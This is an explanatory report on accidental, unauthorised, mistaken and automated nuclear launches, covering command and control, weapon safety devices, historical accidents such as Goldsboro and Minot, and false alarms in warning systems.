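# Accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the risks of automated launch decisions

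## Accidental, unauthorised, mistaken and deliberate nuclear use

A nuclear weapon could explode, or a nuclear missile could be launched, without any government having chosen war. A bomb might go off in a fire, an officer might fire without orders, or a president might retaliate against an attack that never took place. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and the declassified American record alone includes missile explosions, aircraft collisions and the release of weapons. None of the known cases ended in a nuclear explosion. According to Wan's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2019), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), only one person's judgment under pressure prevented one in a few of these cases.

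The events people commonly call "accidental nuclear war" differ in who decides to use the weapons and what they believe when they do, so a measure that prevents one kind may not prevent another. For example, a lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer but not a misinformed president who has the codes.

### Deterrence and survivable forces

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Nuclear deterrence is vulnerable because an attacker may target the weapons that would carry out the threat. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's forces before the enemy can use them, and a second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. If both sides can count on a second strike, neither gains much by going first. Planners therefore value forces that can survive a first strike, above all submarines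 hidden at sea. Bombers can also survive if they leave their bases in time, but missiles in silos are easier to target because an enemy can map their fixed locations years ahead.

According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the United States and the Soviet Union each feared during the Cold War that a first strike would wreck their command systems along with their forces, leaving nobody to order the launch of any surviving weapons. Each therefore built the means to detect an attack and respond before the missiles struck. Launching after sensors report incoming missiles, but before any of them has exploded, is called launch on warning.

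A state that wants this option has to detect an attack, assess it, decide and launch within the flight time of the incoming missile. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts the flight time to the United States at about 30 minutes for a long-range missile from Russia and about 15 minutes for one from a submarine near the US coast.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

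Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn of, decide on, order and carry out nuclear use. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject (2025) cites an estimate that it comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars track the missile in flight. Either can be wrong, so the American warning system uses "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Barrett and colleagues describe a series of conferences to assess a possible attack. A signal from one sensor system prompts a Missile Display Conference, in which operators investigate it. If a second system corroborates the signal, they convene a Threat Assessment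 Conference, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) declares high or low confidence that an attack is under way. High confidence leads to a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president and the secretary of defense. This account draws largely on unclassified work from the 1980s and 1990s, and details may have changed since.

American policy has reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president alone since 1948, as the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) recounts. According to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority, the president hears an assessment and a set of options, chooses from war plans that a military aide carries in a satchel (or asks for a new plan, if there is time), and proves his identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress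 can overrule him.

Staff in a Pentagon war room listen in and turn the president's choice into an order. The Arms Control Association estimates that checking the president's code takes a few seconds and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. The message, which is shorter than a tweet, names the war plan and starting time and supplies an unlock code. It goes straight to the crews of submarines, bombers and underground launch centres. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so about ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world broadcast to submerged submarines, and relay aircraft stand ready in case an attack destroys the ground stations (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025).

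The crews compare the codes in the message with sealed codes in their safes. If they match, the crew of a land-based missile can launch within 60 seconds and a submarine crew within 12 minutes, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) points out that once a nuclear missile is launched, nobody can recall it or order it to destroy itself.

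The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones. If the incoming missiles take half an hour to arrive, at most 28 or 18 minutes remain for everything before the launch. Detection, assessment and briefing take up a good part of that, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service give the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. If the flight takes only 15 minutes, at most 13 minutes remain for land-based missiles and three for submarine-based ones. Barrett and colleagues put the lower end of a leader's decision time at effectively zero. Gronlund and Wright had already found in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (1992) that submarine missiles on flattened paths could arrive in roughly the time a state needs to launch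 its land-based missiles or get its bombers away.

The pressure to decide within minutes comes from the missile silos and command centres. A submarine that the enemy cannot find does not need to fire before the first impact, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a president could therefore delay the response.

Whether a nuclear launch is authorised depends on each state's rules, some of which are secret. France, like the United States, gives its president sole authority to order a launch. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, but outsiders do not know whether a launch needs all three. For China, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* infers from a 2004 military text that the Central Military Commission, or perhaps its chair, holds the power. According to Saltini and colleagues,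 India and Pakistan each have a command authority that is headed by the prime minister and subject to collective oversight.

### Three questions about any launch

The main kinds of nuclear use differ in whether anyone decided to launch or detonate the weapon, whether that person had the authority to do so, and whether the belief behind the decision was true.

| Kind of use | Did anyone decide? | With authority? | On a true belief? | Example |
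|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental use | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | A fire sets off a warhead |
| Unauthorised use | Yes | No | Either | An officer launches without an order |
| Mistaken launch | Yes | Yes | No | A president answers a false alarm |
| Deliberate attack | Yes | Yes | Broadly yes | A government strikes first to win a war |

Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody ordered, caused by a technical fault or a handling error. Unauthorised use is a deliberate act by someone who lacks the authority to order it, regardless of their motive or how accurately they understand events.

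A mistaken launch is harder to guard against than it appears from the table. The proper authority orders it in the false belief that an attack is under way. Safeguards against rogue officers and faulty wiring do not stop it, even when they work as designed, because the codes are valid and the crews are following an authorised order.

A deliberate attack requires authority, broadly correct information and a goal the attacker hopes to achieve. It need not be wise or even legal. An order that a president's advisers thought reckless would still count as deliberate if he understood the situation when he gave it. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal.

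A strike by a government that wrongly fears its rival is about to attack falls between the last two rows. It is not a mistaken launch as defined above, because no attack is under way and no sensor has reported one. Yet the government misjudged its rival's intentions, so it is hard to say that it acted on "broadly correct information". One sensible approach is to classify the strike by whether the government was right about present facts, such as whether missiles are in the air. A wrong forecast of what the rival would do next then counts as an error of judgment within a deliberate attack, though others may prefer to draw the line elsewhere.

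Two further terms describe how a war comes about rather than who gave the final order. Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that grows out of a conventional war or crisis, though neither side intended it at the start. The launch itself may well be deliberate, for example if a government orders it because it is losing its army. Catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party sets off by action or deception. Either can lead to more than one of the types of nuclear use listed in the table.

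### How published classifications differ

Three well-known classifications of the same events differ in ways that can mislead a reader who moves between them. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists seven classes of nuclear war, which it describes as overlapping and incomplete. Barrett and colleagues use three, because they want to model one of them mathematically. Wan uses four, each with its own remedies.

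| Event | National Academies | Barrett and colleagues | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault sets off a warhead | Accidental | Accidental or unauthorized | Accidental |
| An officer fires without orders | Unauthorized | Accidental or unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| A leader answers a false alarm | Misinformed | Inadvertent | Accidental |
| A leader strikes first on accurate information | Preventive, preemptive or escalatory | Deliberate | Doctrinal or escalatory |
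| A conventional war turns nuclear | Escalatory | No separate class | Escalatory |
| Terrorists explode a bomb | Nuclear terrorism, on a separate list | A possible trigger of inadvertent war | Unauthorized |

The three schemes differ most in the false-alarm row, where each uses a different name. Wan, with good reason, distrusts the usual split between intentional and inadvertent use, because a leader who launches on a false alarm acts both on purpose and in error. But he classes such launches as "accidental", alongside technical malfunctions. This groups a head of state's considered order with equipment faults, although better wiring would not prevent the order. The National Academies' term "misinformed" is clearer because it separates the two.

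"Inadvertent" is the most confusing term because sources define it differently. Barrett and colleagues limit it to a launch by a nation that wrongly concludes it is under attack. Wan reports that it is commonly used as an umbrella term for accidental, mistaken and unauthorised use. Saltini and colleagues write of "inadvertent escalation" where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, so that an adversary cannot tell which kind of operation it is watching. The National Academies do not include it as a category. Official usage also varies. The Pentagon lists "accidental, inadvertent, or unauthorized access" to nuclear weapons as if the three were distinct, while the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) refers to "inadvertent or accidental nuclear war" without separating the two. An estimate of the yearly chance of "inadvertent nuclear war" therefore means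 little without a definition of the term.

Sources also define "catalytic" war differently. Wan uses the Cold War sense, in which a third party's actions bring about a war between the two superpowers. Under the National Academies' definition, which does not require a third party to deceive anyone, a catalytic war generally begins when a state turns to nuclear weapons because non-nuclear weapons threaten its existence or that of an ally it has promised to defend.

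The American armed forces instead classify events by whether they could lead to nuclear war. *U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents* reproduces an army regulation of 2000 under which the code word NUCFLASH covers any "accidental, unauthorized, or any other unexplained nuclear detonation", as well as stray missiles and threatening signals on warning systems, if the event could lead to nuclear war. BROKEN ARROW covers accidents that carry no such risk. This system suits officers who have to report an event within minutes, before they can know its cause.

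### Cases that strain the definitions

A silo crew might receive a launch message with valid codes that no president sent, perhaps because an exercise message got onto the live network or an intruder forged one. If the crew launches in the false belief that it has been ordered to, this counts as unauthorised use in the table, because somebody decided to launch but nobody with authority did. It also fits the National Academies' wording, a decision by a subordinate without the leadership's direction. The label sounds unfair because the crew disobeyed no one, and it is appropriate here only if it refers to the missing order and not to the crew's character. Screening officers for loyalty would not have prevented the launch, but a better check on the message might have. In some cases it is unclear whether an order is needed at all. For example, it is still disputed whether the captain of a Soviet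 submarine off Cuba in 1962 had the authority to fire a nuclear torpedo.

If an outsider feeds false data into a warning system and a leader orders a launch in response to an attack that does not exist, the result is both a mistaken launch and a catalytic war, since the first term describes the order and the second its cause. Barrett and colleagues mention a variant in which terrorists overcome one country's safeguards and fire its missiles at the other. The victim is then right that a nuclear attack is under way and right about where it came from, and wrong only in supposing that the other government ordered it. The definition of a mistaken launch therefore has to cover false beliefs about who ordered an attack as well as about whether there is one. On that reading, the victim's retaliation is also a mistaken launch.

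The last case is a hypothetical automated system in which a state connects its warning sensors directly to its missiles, which launch once satellites and radars both indicate an attack of a certain size. If both give a false warning, the program runs exactly as written and launches the missiles, with no officer to review the warning. In 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds misled a Soviet warning satellite, but the officer on duty reported a false alarm.

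None of the four definitions fits:

- Accidental use needs a fault or a handling error, and the launch system had neither. One could blame the sensors, but they may have worked within their known limits.
- Unauthorised use needs someone who lacked authority. Here the proper authorities approved the rule in advance.
- A mistaken launch needs a person with authority who believes that an attack is under way. On the day, the president may have been asleep.
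- A deliberate attack needs correct information and an end in view, and there was no attack to answer.

All four categories rest on the assumption that one person has the authority, forms the belief and makes the decision at a single moment. Automation separates these. When an automated system launches on a false input, the decision was made years earlier by officials with full authority, who believed the rule would fire only under real attack. Nobody believed the false input on the day of the launch. The launch resembles mistaken use if one dates the decision to the approval of the rule, and accidental use if one looks only at the day itself.

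The published schemes classify this case no better. Wan's "accidental" category would cover it, because that category includes false alarms. The National Academies' "misinformed" category would not, because it requires leaders to act on bad information and no leader acted. Under the definitions of Barrett and colleagues, the launch is accidental because leaders did not direct it, or inadvertent if a machine's output counts as a nation's conclusion.

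The case has some basis in reality. Saltini and colleagues list a "fully automated launch system" among the technical means by which a state can ensure that authorised launches go ahead. They also describe "fail-deadly" components, which treat a loss of communication as evidence of attack and may trigger an automated response. With such a component, a broken communication link could supply the false data. In this report, "automated launch" is a separate category, meaning a launch that a machine triggers based on its reading of its inputs, with no further human decision.

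## Keeping weapons from firing without an order

A nuclear state wants its weapons to explode every time the proper authority orders it, and at no other time. Specialists call this the always/never problem. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The final switch* that the two requirements can conflict. A switch that stays open in a plane crash, preventing detonation, may also stay open over the target, and a code kept from thieves may never reach the crew that needs it.

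The first American bombs came close to meeting the requirement that a weapon never detonate without an order. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it by hand, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. A crash before then could set off the chemical explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, regard this as the safest arrangement possible, because the bomb was not a nuclear weapon until the capsule was inserted.

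Inserting the nuclear capsule before use also took time. Planners who feared a surprise attack doubted that crews would have long enough to do it, and nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead on a missile in flight. In the late 1950s the United States therefore introduced sealed-pit weapons, which have the nuclear material (the pit) built in at the factory. According to Crawford (2023), who writes a newsletter on the history of technology, security for the earlier weapons had depended mainly on a hardened vault that few people could enter. Sealed-pit weapons were stored fully assembled and lacked this protection, but engineers could now put safeguards inside them.

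Officials disagreed about how much this change had reduced safety. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". In a study the next year, Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded that forces on constant alert could not be absolutely safe and that designers had to "play the percentages". General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, wrote in the same month as the study of a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. All three documents appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

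### Safeguards inside the weapon

In a typical design, chemical explosives surround the pit and have to go off at many points at once to squeeze it evenly. A fire or a fall is more likely to set them off at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a lopsided explosion releases almost no nuclear energy. The Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. Some early American designs fell well short of this standard, according to Wellerstein. One-point safety makes a weapon only slightly less likely to work when ordered, because no switch has to open in wartime. But it gives no protection if the weapon's own circuits fire all the detonators together.

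Environmental sensing devices are meant to keep a weapon from arming until they detect conditions that it normally meets only on its way to a target. A missile warhead may have to undergo launch acceleration before it can arm. A bomb may need a change in air pressure as it falls, then a delay while it gets clear of the aircraft. If one of these sensors fails in war, the weapon is a dud. The sensors also have a weakness in peacetime, because accidents often reproduce the conditions of delivery. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a bomb cannot distinguish a deliberate release from a fall out of a disintegrating aircraft.

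Engineers in the 1950s also made assumptions about how a damaged weapon would behave, for instance that a short circuit would disable it and that melting solder would break its connections. Plummer and Greenwood say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis, since burnt wiring can send current almost anywhere. Designers also could not foresee every accident. In 1964 a bomber carrying five weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, and the weapons went from extreme cold straight into a fuel fire. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that the designers had not anticipated this combination.

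From the late 1960s, Sandia developed a way to make weapons safe without having to predict what accident might happen. Engineers enclose the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A barrier that blocked all energy at all times would also make the weapon unusable, so it needs a gate that can let energy through for an intended detonation.

A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the electricity needed to detonate a weapon until it receives a particular signal pattern, often of 24 steps. A fire or wiring fault is extremely unlikely to produce that pattern. Most strong links jam after one wrong pattern, so repeated random signals cannot eventually produce the right one. Weapons generally have two strong links of different designs in series. In the first generation of strong links, one responded to a signal that a person intended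 to use the weapon, and the other to the weapon's trajectory.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that engineers design to fail early in an accident. A common example is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. In burning jet fuel, its materials melt before the barrier gives way, and the weapon can no longer fire.

These devices can also stop a weapon that a president wants to use. A strong link jams if it receives a garbled version of a genuine signal, and a weapon whose capacitor has melted cannot be used. Designers try to keep such failures rare, and Sandia Lab News (2013) describes strong links as a way to improve safety without compromising reliability. Strong links also take up space. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the American stockpile still had no pattern-reading strong links because, according to Plummer and Greenwood, there was little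 or no room to add them.

### Codes, pairs and screening

Strong links protect against fires and faults, but a person with the right equipment could supply the right signals. Sandia came to treat preventing this as a separate discipline called use control. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces its history alongside those of safety and physical security.

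The best-known device is the permissive action link, a combination lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the code. Reiter writes in *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* that the United States introduced these locks in 1962, with naval weapons as the main exception. Elliott, in a paper for an MIT course, argues that most control systems arose more from political concerns, such as the deployment of weapons in potentially unstable countries, than from accidents.

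The naval exception makes sense as a choice to put "always" ahead of "never" in the always/never problem. Submarines are supposed to survive a first strike, but their missiles would be useless if they were locked and an attack destroyed headquarters before anyone could send the code. Today's launch message does carry an unlock code, so submarine crews now depend on communications too.

The Soviet Union took longer to adopt locks. Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that orders in the early decades carried codes that units compared with codes the General Staff had distributed in advance, but the weapons had no blocking devices. The codes let a crew check whether an order was genuine but could not stop a crew that meant to disobey. When Soviet designers later built a more robust command system, they aimed to make an unauthorised launch about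 as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

The United States introduced the two-person rule in the late 1950s. Two people have to act at the same time to fire a weapon, so a deranged officer cannot do it alone, though two officers acting together still can. The rule also means that the death or refusal of either person may block a lawful launch.

Personnel screening, which the American forces run as the Personnel Reliability Program, removes people whom supervisors judge unstable or unreliable. It helps both to prevent unauthorised launches and to ensure that valid orders are obeyed, because an officer who might refuse a valid order also counts as unreliable. However, strict screening leaves fewer people to fill the posts, and screeners have to predict how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has experienced.

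Use control also depends on the connection between the crew and the weapon. In October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off a launch centre in Wyoming from its 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the former launch officer Bruce Blair worried that the crews had lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch attempt. This worried him more than whether the missiles had been ready for use, which was the subject of much of the public discussion.

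### The numerical standards and their limits

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the American military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. They still apply:

- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an abnormal environment, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

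For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons that each last 30 years, the first limit amounts to a risk of about one in three million a year (10,000 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 30). The second limit applies to each accident, so the total risk also depends on the number of accidents.

These limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. They cover only nuclear yield, so a weapon could meet them and still scatter plutonium if its chemical explosive went off. They also do not limit the chance of an accidental missile launch, such as India's launch of an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022. Separate rules cover some of these gaps but do not set probabilities. For example, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires two independent measures against every credible scenario that leads to an unintended nuclear explosion or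 a violent reaction of the main explosive.

It is also hard to show that a weapon meets the limits. Wolfgang estimates that testing whether a safety system fails at most once in a million times would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons. Engineers therefore put two systems in series, each with a failure probability of at most one in a thousand, and multiply the probabilities to get at most one in a million. This is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If the same fire or design error could defeat both, the true risk might be much closer to one in a thousand. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that the two strong links do not always have separate weak links, partly for lack of space.

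### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a structural failure in its right wing. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons and each set to "safe".

To arm such a bomb, the crew first pulled a cord in the cockpit to remove its safing pins. The pins had to move horizontally to come out, which should have kept them in place in an accident. But as the aircraft broke up, the weapons bay twisted, pulling the pins out of the first bomb and arming a generator that powered it as it fell. The pressure switches then operated, the parachute opened, the timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the firing signal. The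 bomb did not explode because the one remaining barrier, a ready-safe switch that a crew member had to set from the cockpit, had not been set.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never activated the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the arming switch, the same kind that had saved the first bomb, to "armed", but it also damaged the contacts that the switch needed to work. Sandia's accounts conflict on whether the second bomb's chemical explosive went off. A 1987 review reports that it did, while Wolfgang, and Plummer and Greenwood, report that it did not.

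The first bomb had two independent barriers against this accident, the pins and the ready-safe switch, and one of them failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts five of the bomb's six safety devices as having failed, but those were not five separate failures. As the 1987 review explains, everything after the arming of the generator followed from the bomb's fall.

The switch that prevented the detonation was not reliable either. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein describes, engineers mention some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated inadvertently. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) covered the publication of a memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, called it "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The switch did what its makers intended, but with so many failures elsewhere, that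 is weak evidence that it would have worked a second time.

The lanyard illustrates the always/never problem. It let the crew arm the bomb from the cockpit, but in the crash it pulled out the pins that were supposed to keep the bomb safe. Power had complained about the lanyards for operational reasons two years earlier, and a programme to remove them was already under way when the aircraft crashed.

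### Damascus, Vilyuchinsk and Minot

In September 1980 an Air Force repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. It rolled off a work platform, bounced and punctured a pressurised fuel tank. The crew evacuated. About eight hours after the puncture, fuel vapour exploded and blew the missile through the silo door. It landed about a thousand feet away. Searchers recovered the section containing the warhead intact, and there was no radioactive contamination.

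In the Damascus accident, the maintenance procedure and the fuel tank failed, and evacuation and expert help did not prevent the explosion, but the warhead's protections worked. Plummer and Greenwood include Damascus among the accidents that exposed a weapon to conditions similar to those during delivery, so a sensor for launch acceleration might not have been enough protection by itself.

Podvig describes a similar accident at Vilyuchinsk, on Russia's Kamchatka peninsula, in September 1977. Human error damaged the fuel tanks of a nuclear-armed R-29 missile while a submarine was loading it. The missile caught fire and exploded, and its warhead landed in the water undamaged. As at Damascus, the first barrier, careful handling, failed, but the warhead survived.

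Ten years earlier, two Soviet missiles had exploded in their silos. According to an official account, there were no other such explosions, which Podvig attributes partly to new procedures that had crews fit the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fuelled. The Soviet Union also did not fly its bombers on armed patrols, which ruled out an accident like Goldsboro. However, it lost three submarines with 25 nuclear weapons aboard. Few records are available, but Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

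In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52. Several people should have checked whether the missiles carried live warheads, but none followed the procedure. The aircraft stood unguarded overnight, flew 1,500 miles to Louisiana and stood unguarded for nine more hours before a maintenance crew noticed the warheads. By then, the weapons had been missing for 36 hours without anyone in the Air Force realising.

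This was a failure of custody. The safeguards inside a warhead do not show that it is on the wrong aircraft, and the standards for accidental explosions do not cover whether anyone knows where it is. A thief would still have had to defeat those safeguards, but would have had time and privacy to try.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought draw different lessons from such cases. One starts from *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are eventually inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to intervene. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) applied this argument to American nuclear forces and added that secrecy and self-protection keep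 military organisations from learning from their mistakes.

High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They concluded that an organisation can do this if its leaders put safety first, it has backups for people and equipment, trained staff can act on the spot, and it keeps learning from errors.

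High-reliability theorists and their critics disagree most sharply about backups. The theorists argue that a second device can work if the first fails. According to Reiter's summary, the critics reply that redundancy can make a system too complex and produce unexpected interactions, so that a device added for safety causes an accident.

The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had silenced the station. In November 1961 headquarters lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time and ordered its alert force to prepare for take-off. The alert ended after the bomber's crew reached the station by radio. A single telephone switch had failed, and the separate backup circuits that the telephone company had promised did not exist.

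In January 1968 a B-52 on this patrol crashed near Thule with four nuclear weapons aboard and contaminated the area. The bomber was there because the patrol served as a backup for the warning station. The United States ended airborne alert the next day. It is hard to say whether the patrol made nuclear war less likely overall, but it clearly created a risk that nuclear weapons would burn near a warning station.

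Goldsboro also fits Perrow's account, because the twisting airframe set off a rapid sequence that the designers had intended only for war. Minot fits it badly, because the task was simple and there were 36 hours to catch the mistake. High-reliability theorists could blame poor discipline, which better leadership can correct. Sagan's side could answer that having several checks encouraged each person to leave the checking to someone else. The known facts do not settle which explanation is right.

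The evidence on learning from accidents is mixed. Crashes led to the 1968 limits, the strong and weak links and the end of airborne alert. But a Sandia review in the mid-1970s found that, for some accident conditions, nobody could predict how likely a nuclear explosion was. Senior officials chose more studies and gradual improvement, reasoning that no accidental nuclear explosion had happened. Sandia then identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted its recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four types remained a concern.

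The officials' reasoning was weak. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each accident is assumed to have had the same chance of causing one, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 9% per accident. The record is even less informative because in some of the accidents the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb. It is compatible with the one-in-a-million standard, but also with a risk tens of thousands of times higher.

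Normal-accident theory better explains the Goldsboro and Thule accidents. High-reliability theorists are right that organisations can reduce the danger, but the clearest improvements in these cases came when armed bombers stopped flying and Soviet crews stopped putting warheads on missiles that still needed fuel. Both changes simplified the system without adding a device that had to work in an emergency.

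### What locks cannot do

The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) forbids anyone to deliberately arm or launch a nuclear weapon except under war orders or "when directed by competent authority". The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so a lock cannot prevent a launch that a president recklessly orders. It also cannot stop officers whose government has given them both the codes and the authority to launch in advance.

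The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* calls for measures to ensure authorised use as well as to prevent unauthorised acts. Under the department's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), the protections on weapons delivered to the military must be consistent with its operational requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the four basic military standards did not change in substance from 1960 until a 2024 revision, which gave more weight to cybersecurity.

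Locks cannot prevent a launch based on a false warning, because the order would carry genuine codes. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that an accidental explosion usually requires several failures, while a mistaken launch may require very few, or even one. The remaining barriers are people who doubt their instruments or their orders.

Podvig gives an example from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction automatically sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. Their judgment prevented a wider false alert, but it would also have kept most of the force from responding if the order had been genuine.

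## False alarms and launch on warning

A missile warning system that never gave a false alarm would probably miss some real launches. American satellites compare the heat of a burning rocket motor with recordings of earlier launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979 and another 78 that operators held because a detection might threaten North America. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the next level up. One was a real Soviet training launch whose projected course looked unusual, and the other three were errors. At the time of the report, no alarm had ever led to a Missile Attack Conference, the level that brings in the president.

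### From an alarm to a launch order

In an attack on the United States, satellites should detect the launches first. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars farther north would pick up long-range missiles several minutes later. In 1980 the satellites and the main coastal radars sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results.

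American forces begin to react before anyone decides to retaliate. In 1980 the duty controller at Strategic Air Command could send bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start their engines without waiting for a conference. A Threat Assessment Conference could put airborne command posts in the air. These steps help forces and commanders survive an attack, but neither launches a weapon. In a 1975 report described by the National Security Archive (2019), RAND estimated that land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

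An alarm about a submarine-launched missile leaves much less time. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, once received an early-morning call falsely reporting such a launch off the coast of Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he told his superior that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". This was probably the alarm of October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.

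The Soviet procedure had an extra stage. Podvig reconstructs it as follows:

1. The warning system generates an alarm and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
2. The General Staff's command centre checks the alarm, and its duty officer connects the political and military leaders in a conference call.
3. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals known as Cheget. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
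4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders then order a launch or decide against one.

An American president may order a launch on sensor warnings alone, but the Soviet procedure normally also required evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This requirement helped guard against false alarms, because a software fault or an odd reflection can produce a convincing picture of missiles in flight but cannot cause an explosion.

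### Launching before, during or after the first explosions

A state can launch before its enemy does, while enemy missiles are in flight, or after the first warhead has exploded, and each option risks different mistakes.

A pre-emptive strike is a launch before the enemy launches. It relies on a forecast based on signs such as the dispersal of enemy forces, which may be wrong even if every sensor works. Launch on warning is a launch while enemy missiles are believed to be in flight, so a false alarm is enough to cause it. A false alarm alone cannot cause a launch if a state waits for an explosion, but an accidental explosion still might. Podvig reports, however, that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single detonation, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident.

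States that wait before retaliating can wait for different lengths of time. In the 1970s the Soviet Union planned to absorb the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survived, which strategists call a ride-out. In the early 1980s it began moving to what Podvig calls "launch from under attack", in which missiles leave their silos after the first explosions, while other warheads are still arriving. This required silos and missiles that could still work after a nearby nuclear explosion.

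During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the similar American term "launch under attack" as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. They defined launch on warning the same way. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, believed that commanders understood "launch under attack" more narrowly in practice, because they would have waited for some confirmation. Alan Phillips, a physician who campaigned against launch on warning, complains in the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* that military spokesmen have sometimes denied having a policy of launch on warning while admitting to launch under attack. The official definitions do not support that distinction.

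### American false alarms

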